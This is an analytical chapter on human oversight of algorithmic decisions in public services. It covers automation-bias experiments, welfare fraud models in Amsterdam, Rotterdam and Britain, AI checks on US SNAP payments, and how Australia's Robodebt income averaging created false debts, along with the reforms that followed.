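A field experiment in college admissions shows how misleading agreement can be. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a selective American university whose admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, with no indication of how uncertain it was. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but trained on slightly different years of data. The models gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants, and the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

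Officers admitted far more of the applicants with high scores, but they seem mostly to have favored those applicants for their own reasons rather than because of the algorithm. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the likelihood of admission by only 0.4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The result is only partly reassuring. The margin of error extends up to about 1 percentage point, and only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, so the higher score could have raised an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter. The experiment also doesn't show whether officers ignored the scores or used them with sensible caution. The university presented its score as a rough guide to where to spend attention, so police who must attach a set of measures to each rating may well respond differently.

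### Experiments on why people miss errors

Critics fear that low override rates reflect automation bias, the tendency to defer to an algorithm's advice. Selective adherence is a different problem, in which officials follow the advice mainly when it matches what they already believe about a group. An officer who thinks that immigrant women exaggerate might accept their low ratings but raise those of Spanish women who gave the same answers, and the overall override rate would look normal.

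Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for both problems in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs, using a prediction of how well each teacher would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Both groups followed the prediction about equally. This held for two samples of the public, with 605 and 904 people, and for 1,345 civil servants. Participants might still have deferred too much to both the algorithm and the expert, since the experiments only compared the two.

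The second experiment also tested selective adherence. Members of the public were more likely to follow a prediction that fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that officials were more alert after a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. The officials' result may therefore not hold at other times, and the evidence for selective adherence comes from members of the public judging an imagined case. An agency could check its own staff by comparing how often they override the same rating for different groups of people.

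An online experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024) is more worrying, and Lee and colleagues cite it as a warning about human oversight. Participants could adjust recommendations before they took effect. They made smaller changes to an algorithm's recommendations than to another person's, and were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. On average, their adjustments made the final decisions worse.

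Allegheny's call screeners did the opposite when a software fault gave them bad scores. They had heard the caller and could open the family's records, whereas someone who has only the recommendation has no good way to tell whether it is bad. On this reading, a Spanish officer who has talked to the neighbors is in the screeners' position, while one who has only filled in the form is closer to Sele and Chugunova's participants.

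### Telling agreement from rubber-stamping

The most direct test is to put deliberate errors among the cases officers review. A police force could take closed cases whose outcome it knows, change some of the ratings, and count how many of the wrong ones officers correct. Airport security already does something similar, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The test must include correct ratings too, because otherwise an officer who raised every rating would get a perfect result. In domestic violence work, it should use only closed or invented cases, so that no woman goes without protection because of a test.

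Deliberately planted errors measure a station's catch rate more precisely than one officer's. If an officer catches 15 of 20, that officer's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 95 percent. With 200 planted errors across a station, the margin shrinks to about 6 points either way.

Time per case is easier to measure because the software can record it. If officers confirm long, complicated files as quickly as simple ones, they are probably not reading them. But a long time doesn't prove that anyone thought about the rating: police interviewed Escarraman for about five hours and still sent her away with a rating of "negligible". A quick confirmation can also be careful, since an officer who has spent all afternoon on a case may need only seconds to confirm a rating that is plainly right.

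An agency can also check whether officials overruled ratings it now knows were wrong more often than they overruled the rest. Researchers did this with Allegheny's faulty scores and found good evidence that staff were actually reviewing them. Spain may be able to run a similar check if any of the faults the ministry must now disclose led to wrong ratings.

A rating can be correct even if the woman is later attacked. According to the ministry's figures, about 14 percent of women rated as low risk reported being harmed again, which is also what would happen if their risk had been accurately forecast at 14 percent. A rating should count as a mistake if the officer had, or could easily have obtained, information that pointed to a higher level. Specialists could identify these mistakes by reassessing a random sample of women without seeing the original ratings.

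Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggests that people record their own decision before they see the software's. With VioGén, an officer would choose a risk level, see the software's rating, and then make a final choice. The agency could then see how often officers disagreed with the software but adopted its rating, and whether their first judgments were better than the software's. However, people who have already committed themselves may dismiss a score that should change their minds, as the Douglas County child-protection teams usually did. A police force could limit this risk by asking for a first judgment in only a random tenth of cases, which would still provide 10,000 first judgments for every 100,000 cases.

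## Algorithms that choose whom to investigate: welfare fraud

In Spain's VioGén system, every woman who reports violence gets a rating, and an officer who has met her can raise it. Welfare agencies have far more claims than they can investigate for fraud, so their investigators consider only the claims that a model has flagged. An official then decides whether to refuse the claim, demand money back or leave it alone. Agencies therefore describe these models as decision support and say that a person always makes the final decision. This is usually true, but a claimant who is cleared has still been through an investigation.

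### What a flag costs someone who did nothing wrong

Suppose a model flags Ana, the cleaner whose employer paid her three months' wages at once, because her income jumped. An investigator asks for her bank statements, reads her payslips and correctly clears her five weeks later. By then Ana has missed a rent payment and shown a stranger what she bought that spring, but the agency's records show no adverse decision.

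Welfare fraud investigations can be intrusive. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials in Amsterdam can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes without warning. Payments may be late during an investigation. More than half of the city's investigations of new applications find no wrongdoing. Stevens's *Risky business* describes claimants in Britain who lost their benefits for months after officials flagged them as a high fraud risk. Kate Osamor, a member of Parliament, had heard from 29 constituents whose payments were suspended.

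The delay is partly the agency's choice. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes. BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that the department stopped pausing claims during these checks after complaints from claimants and politicians. An agency that keeps paying will sometimes have to recover money later, but people with correct claims no longer go without income because of a mistaken flag.

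Human review also can't correct unequal selection. Suppose the east and west of a city each have 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. A model flags 400 claims in the east and 200 in the west, and within each district it does no better than chance. If investigators then decide every case correctly, they will penalize 20 people in the east and 10 in the west. They will also investigate 380 people with correct claims in the east and 190 in the west. Nobody in the east could win an appeal, because every decision is right, so the disparity shows up only if someone compares how often the model flags claims in each district.

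### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Over six years, Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

*The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, says an algorithm played "a leading role" in the scandal. The tax authority, which paid the benefit, used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The highest-scoring applications went to an official, who could not see why they had scored high. The model made foreigners more likely to come under suspicion.

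The model did not determine what happened to the parents it selected. The tax authority and the courts then read the law to mean that a parent who couldn't prove they had paid some small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Officials refused payment plans to parents they had labeled as fraudsters, often on little evidence, and withheld documents that parents needed for their appeals. Many parents also came under suspicion without being selected by the model, because investigators distrusted the childcare agency they used and stopped payments to its customers as a group. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges.

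Removing the model would therefore not have prevented the scandal. Under a milder law, most wrongly flagged parents would only have had to do some paperwork, although foreigners would still have had more.

Rotterdam used a model to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports found that it ranked people partly on their clothing and how well they spoke Dutch, and that it targeted single mothers from migrant backgrounds. The model could use clothing only because officials had recorded it, so their impressions of people became part of a score that looked objective. The city told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. It later suspended the system.

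### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model for screening new welfare applications that it began designing in 2019. Caseworkers read every application and sent the suspicious ones to the city's enforcement department. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year, and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection by catching mistakes before it paid out benefits.

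Smart Check's designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine-learning model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each fact about a person, so staff can see which facts raised a score. The model used 15 facts, such as whether the person had applied for benefits before, how much they owned and how many addresses the city had on file for them. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out facts that can suggest a person's ethnicity, such as postal codes.

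An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's public description of the tool, one employee then checked whether the application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, from the department that pays benefits, made the decision. Staff had training and written instructions against trusting the model too much. They could also refer an application that the model had not flagged. On paper, this process had more human review than most of the systems in the earlier sections.

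The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. First, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that city staff admitted the label "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. If caseworkers had been too quick to apply it to foreigners, the model could learn to do the same. Second, more than half of the training cases had the label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

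The second problem can distort the scores badly. Suppose a pattern of assets and addresses is one and a half times as common among applications that merit investigation as among those that don't. In training data split evenly between the two, an application with that pattern has a 60 percent chance of meriting investigation, which is above the cutoff. If only 7 percent of ordinary applications merit investigation, an ordinary application with the same pattern has about a 10 percent chance.

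### The claimants who said no

The city asked many outsiders to review its plans. Its data protection officer, a municipal commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte approved them, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefits recipients and their advocates, did not.

City staff first presented the plan to the council in the fall of 2021. The council's objections led the city to use fewer facts and to drop age from the model. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. Only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered it disproportionate to run every applicant through an algorithm.

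The city's best answer was that caseworkers already screened every application, so the model would not increase the number of people screened. The model was also meant to detect honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud. But the council's concern about who bore the risk was reasonable. If the model worked, the city would save money and some applicants would avoid an investigation, but if it failed, others would be investigated who otherwise would not have been. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were "very scared there was going to be another scandal", and the city went ahead without its agreement.

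### One model with two opposite biases

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model did not use nationality or gender, but it was still 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

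Whether this amounts to bias against foreigners depends on how one measures it. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first model, converted to 1,000 applicants in each group:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Without Dutch citizenship | Dutch citizens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Flagged wrongly | 177 | 137 |
| Flagged correctly | 353 | 209 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 33% | 40% |

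The city compared the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. By this measure the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, with 177 wrong flags against 137 for Dutch applicants. But a Dutch applicant could use the last row to argue that the city would be investigating Dutch citizens on weaker grounds, because the model was wrong about 40 percent of the Dutch citizens it flagged, compared with 33 percent of everyone else it flagged.

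Neither side has made a mistake in the arithmetic. The measures disagree because more of the non-Dutch applications merited investigation, at least according to the labels. Lighthouse's other figures imply that about 597 of every 1,000 did, compared with 470 of every 1,000 Dutch ones. (Both numbers are far above the 7 percent that caseworkers normally flagged, so the table does not describe ordinary applicants.)

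The city could make the two measures agree, but if the Dutch column stayed the same, this would create a new inequality. The model could wrongly flag only 137 non-Dutch applicants. Those would have to be 40 percent of its non-Dutch flags, so it could correctly flag only 209. It would make 40 fewer wrong flags but miss 144 applications that it now flags correctly. It would then catch 44 percent of the Dutch applications that merited investigation but only 35 percent of the non-Dutch ones.

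A more accurate model would make all these gaps smaller, but no model is perfect, so someone has to choose which gap matters most. Amsterdam chose to spread wrongful investigations evenly because of the harm they do. It saw the share of flags that are wrong as a measure of efficiency. The argument for equalizing that share instead is that a given score should mean the same thing for everyone. Otherwise, investigators ought to trust a flag less for some people than for others.

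All these comparisons also depend on the officials' labels. If officials were more willing to call an application suspicious when the applicant was not Dutch, some of the 353 "correct" flags were wrong, and the model was more biased against non-Dutch applicants than any of the measures suggest.

### Correcting the bias

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting, which means making some training cases count for more than others. In an invented example, the data contain 100 applicants with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 merited investigation, and 100 with a Western nationality, of whom 40 did. In the non-Western group, the developers count each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25 cases. In the Western group, they count each of the 40 who merited investigation as 1.25 cases and each of the other 60 as 0.83. Each group now adds up to 50 cases that merited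 investigation and 50 that did not, so the model should be much less likely to treat facts associated with nationality as signs that an applicant merits investigation.

On the old applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in the city's internal tests it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse found that the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong had grown, as had the gap between how often the model wrongly flagged full-time parents and other people. The city had not tried to correct the model's bias against men, and had not checked for bias involving parents.

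Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, had warned of a similar problem. Reweighting by nationality could make the model fair to migrants on average while it still discriminated against migrant women, or against those in certain neighborhoods. A city can keep checking smaller groups, but eventually they contain too few people for it to tell bias from chance.

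### The live pilot

The model screened nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer. The share of flagged applications that merited investigation barely changed.

The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than other applicants, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

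Lighthouse thinks the city set the cutoff too low, which would explain the extra investigations. The model was trained on files in which problems were common, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. A higher cutoff would have produced fewer flags and, if the model ranked people at all well, a larger share of them would have been correct. The pilot therefore tested a badly set cutoff as well as the model's ranking, much as the bail experiment in Dane County did.

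The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 20 percent of 800 women and 16.4 percent of 800 men, the rate for women would be 22 percent higher. A model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large about 6 percent of the time. The staff who judged the flags may also have affected the result. A flag counted as wrong when they decided the application did not merit investigation, so if they gave women the benefit of the doubt more often, the model would appear biased against women.

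Unusually, Amsterdam had measured its caseworkers' bias before the pilot. Like the model in the pilot, they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. So the city knew how the model compared with caseworkers on old applications, but it gave up that comparison when the model went live. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. The city describes staff checking applications after the model had flagged them. Such a check can identify wrong flags, but it can't show whom the caseworkers would have flagged without the model.

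The finding that the model was no better than caseworkers therefore comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the applicants in the summer of 2023 may have differed from earlier ones. The city could have avoided this problem by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers as before. With only 800 applications in each half, it would still have had trouble measuring bias, but it could have fairly tested whether the model led to more investigations.

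De Koning wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed such bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, is uneasy about that decision because the city went back to relying on caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. Berkers is right that stopping the model did not make the process fair. But the model led to more investigations without finding errors any more efficiently, and that was reason enough to stop it, whatever its bias. The city could still use its measurements of bias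 to retrain the caseworkers.

### Britain's model for advance payments

DWP has used a machine-learning model on Universal Credit for longer and on many more people. New claimants usually wait weeks for a first payment and can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The department put these requests online, and fraudsters exploited this. The model flags high-risk requests, and an employee then approves or declines each one. Delays can be especially harmful because people ask for an advance when they have no money to live on while they wait.

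In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) reports the department's first figures on the model's results. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests it had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. It credits its other controls with preventing much more fraud and has not said what the model cost. The BBC report cites a DWP projection that AI could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31 through better targeting, so the department expects future models to do far better than this one.

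The evidence on bias conflicts, as it does in Amsterdam. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis from February 2024 that found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In a later assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP reported "minimal concerns" about discrimination but said it would retrain the model.

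As Trendall explains, the later assessment found that the model was more likely to flag non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but that staff rejected the same share of flagged requests from both groups. Whether the model treats the two groups equally therefore depends on whether fairness is measured by how often people are flagged or by how often the flags are right. People aged 35 and over fare worse than younger people on both measures, because the model flags them more often and is right about them less often. Since neither measure excuses the age disparity, it is a stronger reason to retrain the model than the nationality disparity.

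Britain's watchdog for the rights of EU citizens saw confidential material and accepted the Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). But Amsterdam's first model didn't use nationality either. DWP can't measure disparities for some characteristics. Amnesty International told Parliament that DWP's data systems did not allow the department to test for bias by race or gender.

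DWP gives staff a mixture of high-risk requests and requests from a control group, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its public record of the tool. This part of the design is worth copying because reviewers can't assume that every request is suspicious, which should reduce automation bias. If the control requests are a random sample, the department can also compare how often staff reject each kind, a comparison that Amsterdam lost.

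### A test on Universal Credit reviews

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 19, 2026) reported that DWP was testing a second use of AI. A model helps select existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claim is correct. The department says staff will make all the decisions, and the live test is limited so far. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) counts more than 1 million of these reviews by March 2025.

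There is a good argument for choosing these cases more carefully. Only 20 percent of the claims that staff reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), so 80 of every 100 reviews found nothing wrong. If a model doubled the success rate to 40 percent, the department could find the same 20 errors with 50 reviews and trouble only 30 people needlessly. But it could also keep doing 100 reviews and find 40 errors, which would spare fewer people, and an agency with a savings target will be tempted to do that.

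In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. In its reply, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP said that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave no figures. That statement can be consistent with both models, because one sends requests to an employee and the other selects claims for an accuracy check, though a claimant who has to send in documents may not notice the difference between these and a fraud investigation.

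*Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), based on interviews with 22 people who had been through a Targeted Case Review, raises significant doubts about whether the process can stay fair as the program grows. *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (Disability News Service, 2026) describes the harm repeated reviews did to Jane, a 64-year-old woman in Bristol with a history of suicidal thoughts. She attempted suicide because of the distress of a review that began in August 2024. The department started another less than three months after that one ended, although it is supposed to wait at least six, and another in November 2026. It has apologized and told her there will be no more reviews.

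Nothing connects Jane's reviews to the AI model. But a model that relies on facts that rarely change, such as someone's housing or health, will tend to pick the same people repeatedly. An agency that uses such a model needs a firm limit on how often it can select the same person, and a way to exempt people whom a review would endanger.

### Finding errors in American food assistance

American states are buying similar tools for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million people buy food. The federal government has always paid for the benefits themselves, but under a 2025 law most states that make too many payment errors will have to pay part of the cost, some from October 2027. The threshold is an error rate of 6 percent, and a state's share can reach 15 percent (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*). The national error rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal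 year 2025, and 35 states were at risk of having to pay.

Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies before the state approves a case. It carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per review. Nevada spent about $1 million on software that gives cases a risk score. The vendor reports that the software helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months, and the state says it has not led to wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same software, and Florida lawmakers have approved $4 million for their own tool.

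Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers make the decisions. Checking a case before payment can prevent an overpayment that the family would later have to repay, but an eligible family may wait longer for food. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case with nothing wrong, and the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union has requested records about the tool, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

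Those missing figures matter more because of how the government counts errors. The error rate includes payments that are too high or too low, but it leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turns away (Michigan Advance, *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). The government measures those mistakes separately, and they don't affect what a state has to pay.

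Suppose a tool flags 100 applications as doubtful, each for $200 a month in benefits, and 70 of the households are eligible. Approving them all would add $6,000 a month to the state's payment errors, while refusing them all would add no payment errors but deny help to 70 eligible households. A caseworker who can't tell which 70 are eligible, and whose managers are worried about the error rate, has a reason to refuse. The state can reduce that pressure by tracking how many eligible people staff refuse or delay after a flag, and holding managers responsible for that number as well as the error rate.

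## Debts and penalties issued without human review: Robodebt and Michigan

Australia and Michigan let software decide against people without an official's review. In Amsterdam, by contrast, an official had to find something wrong with a flagged welfare application before the city acted against the applicant. Under the scheme widely known as Robodebt, Australia told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed the government money. Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of fraud through its unemployment system, MiDAS. Both systems treated a mismatch between two sets of records as proof unless the person showed otherwise.

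### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers tell the tax office what they paid each worker, often as one figure for the whole year. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the payments, had compared the two sets of records for years before Robodebt.

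*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a 2023 post on the law blog barnoldlaw, reproduces the royal commission's overview of how staff used to handle mismatches. Each year they picked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the person to see if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to say more precisely what it had paid and when. DHS raised a debt, if at all, only after these checks.

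The government adopted the new scheme in its 2015 budget, and it initially covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The government expected the budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme, and the savings depended on taking staff out of the process. Software compared the records, and people whose records differed got a letter telling them to go online and explain the difference. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and calculated a debt. In September 2016 DHS began sending 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers used to review in a year.

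Robodebt's software applied fixed rules that people at DHS had written, and used no machine learning. Its central error was therefore a human decision, which anyone who read the rules could have found.

### How averaging creates a debt

Ben, a hypothetical warehouse worker, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. He then loses his job and spends the other 13 on benefits, truthfully reporting that he has no income. His employer reports his total pay for the year, A$26,000, to the tax office. Dividing this by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which he earned nothing.

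The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar a claimant earns above A$150.

| Per fortnight | While working (13 fortnights) | While on benefits (13 fortnights) |
|---|---:|---:|
| What Ben earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes he earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | None | A$550 |
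| Benefit due if averaging were right | A$125 | A$125 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$425 |

Ben owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of 13 times A$425, or A$5,525. DHS added a 10 percent penalty to debts, which would bring the total to A$6,077.50.

Ben and his employer both reported the right amounts. The scheme wrongly used a yearly total as evidence of when he earned the money. If his income had really been spread evenly across the year, he would also have qualified for A$125 in each fortnight he worked, but the scheme checked only for debts.

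Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay is steady over exactly the period the employer reports. Peter Whiteford, an Australian National University professor who analyzed the scheme for the royal commission, explains on Austaxpolicy that this is unlikely for many people without standard full-time jobs. It is especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

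The method can also miss real debts. A claimant who secretly earned A$300 every second fortnight would have an averaged income of A$150 a fortnight. Under the rules in the example, that would not reduce their benefit, even though they were overpaid A$75 in each fortnight with earnings.

DHS had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often after the person agreed that the result matched their real income. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* quotes Whiteford's first reaction in 2017 to the idea that the department now relied on averaging: "they can't possibly have done that".

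The scheme's software also had bugs. It could count the same wages twice when employer names didn't match, and it sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared. DHS could have fixed these bugs, but that would not have saved the scheme, because averaging was part of its design.

### Who had to prove what

Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. Recipients now had to find evidence that they didn't owe a debt, whereas DHS had previously had to find evidence that they did. Such a reversal matters most when the person who must now provide the evidence is less able to get it. DHS had legal powers to demand wage records from employers. Ben would have had to find payslips from up to five years earlier, although DHS's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people didn't want a former boss to learn that they had been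 on welfare.

A debt was therefore the default, and people often failed to overturn it because they didn't know about it. DHS wrote to former claimants at old addresses, or through online accounts they had little reason to check. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. At that rate, 20,000 letters a week would leave about 12,000 people a week facing an averaged debt without having responded. According to DHS's figures, by January 27, 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

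Replying could also lead to a debt. If Ben had logged on, he would have seen his employer's name and the A$26,000, both correct, and might well have confirmed them. Nothing on the screen warned people that the software would then average the figure. The debt notice didn't explain the calculation either, which hid the error from the people best placed to notice it. To push people online, DHS had also left the compliance team's phone number off its letters.

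The commission found no sign that anyone had considered the legal grounds for the 10 percent penalty. The penalty required proof that the person had failed to report a change in income, and later internal advice seems to have treated the averaged debt as evidence of that failure. Ben would therefore have paid the penalty even though he had reported correctly every fortnight.

By January 2017 newspapers were reporting on families who received debt notices at Christmas and on a young man's suicide. In the commission's view, the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but it ran for almost three more years.

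### The warnings

The Social Security Act based entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight. In November 2014, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, received advice against averaging. A briefing to ministers the following February noted that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said it would not. The proposal didn't mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the department would assess income the same way as before.

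Some people won their appeals. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the commission counted 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate. In another 114 cases, the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances. DHS disagreed with the rulings against it but didn't refer them for appeal, as it should have. Instead, it gathered better evidence for the person who had won and kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal's first-level decisions were not public, which made them easier to ignore.

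Staff also objected. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes a February 2017 email from DHS employee Colleen Taylor to the department's head, Kathryn Campbell. Taylor feared that others were misleading Campbell, and wrote that there had been "a very dramatic change" in how the department assessed income and recovered debts, while the government was publicly insisting that nothing had changed.

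The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, investigated that year and asked about legal advice. DSS supplied a new in-house opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no legislation or case law. When the Ombudsman pressed for the 2014 advice, senior officials played down its significance with an untrue account of how the scheme had since changed. The Ombudsman's report, to which DHS staff contributed substantially, wrongly concluded that the rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal, which made it harder for others to stop the scheme.

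In 2018 a private law firm told DSS in a draft that averaging tax data in this way was not permissible. DSS never asked for a final version. Two court cases forced the government to address the question. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached much the same conclusion as the firm. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income that November, five years after the first advice, and settled one of the cases with a court declaration that such averages could not establish a debt.

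### Refunds and compensation

In 2020 the government agreed to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totaling A$1.751 billion. Some recipients had probably been overpaid, but the scheme had not produced the evidence to show who or by how much. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the net cost to the government at about A$565 million.

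A refund doesn't compensate people for the years they spent worrying or dealing with debt collectors. The royal commission thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and preferred higher welfare payments for everyone, SBS reported. The evidence it uncovered helped people who had already settled a class action seek more compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due compensation. In September 2026, Parliament passed a law so that recipients would not lose part of the money to tax or have their benefits cut because of it, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*.

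Few individuals faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared four other people, including Campbell and Scott Morrison. Morrison had approved the proposal as social services minister and later became prime minister.

### Which reforms Australia has enacted

The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which directly concerned automation. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, under which people would have a clear path to review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules. It also recommended considering a new or expanded body to monitor and audit such systems. Services Australia, as DHS is now called,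 says the government accepted 56 of the recommendations, some only in principle, though accepting a recommendation to consider a change does not commit the government to making it.

By early December 2026 Australia had neither the framework nor the auditing body. In July, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a joint release by Rowland, Wells and other ministers, still listed the framework as something to develop. On September 7 Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a bill that would require risk assessments, explanations, a public register of systems and a power for humans to override high-risk decisions. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports her complaint that an automated tool that staff could not correct had meanwhile been deciding older people's care funding. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own safeguards,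 according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). The same page cites a finding that at least 23 agencies use automated decisions and only four disclose this on their websites.

Parliament has made narrower changes. A 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, due to take effect on December 10, 2026, requires organizations, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies certain decisions that computers make using personal information. A new tribunal replaced the old one in 2024, and Parliament revived an expert council to monitor the administrative review system. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the government's drafting office, tells departments that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make administrative decisions under that legislation.

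Express legal authority for a computer to decide what someone owes would not have made averaging lawful, because the Social Security Act would still have required the use of actual fortnightly income. Terry Carney, a law professor who ruled against Robodebt as a tribunal member, assesses the reforms in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He thinks they protect individuals better than before but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes.

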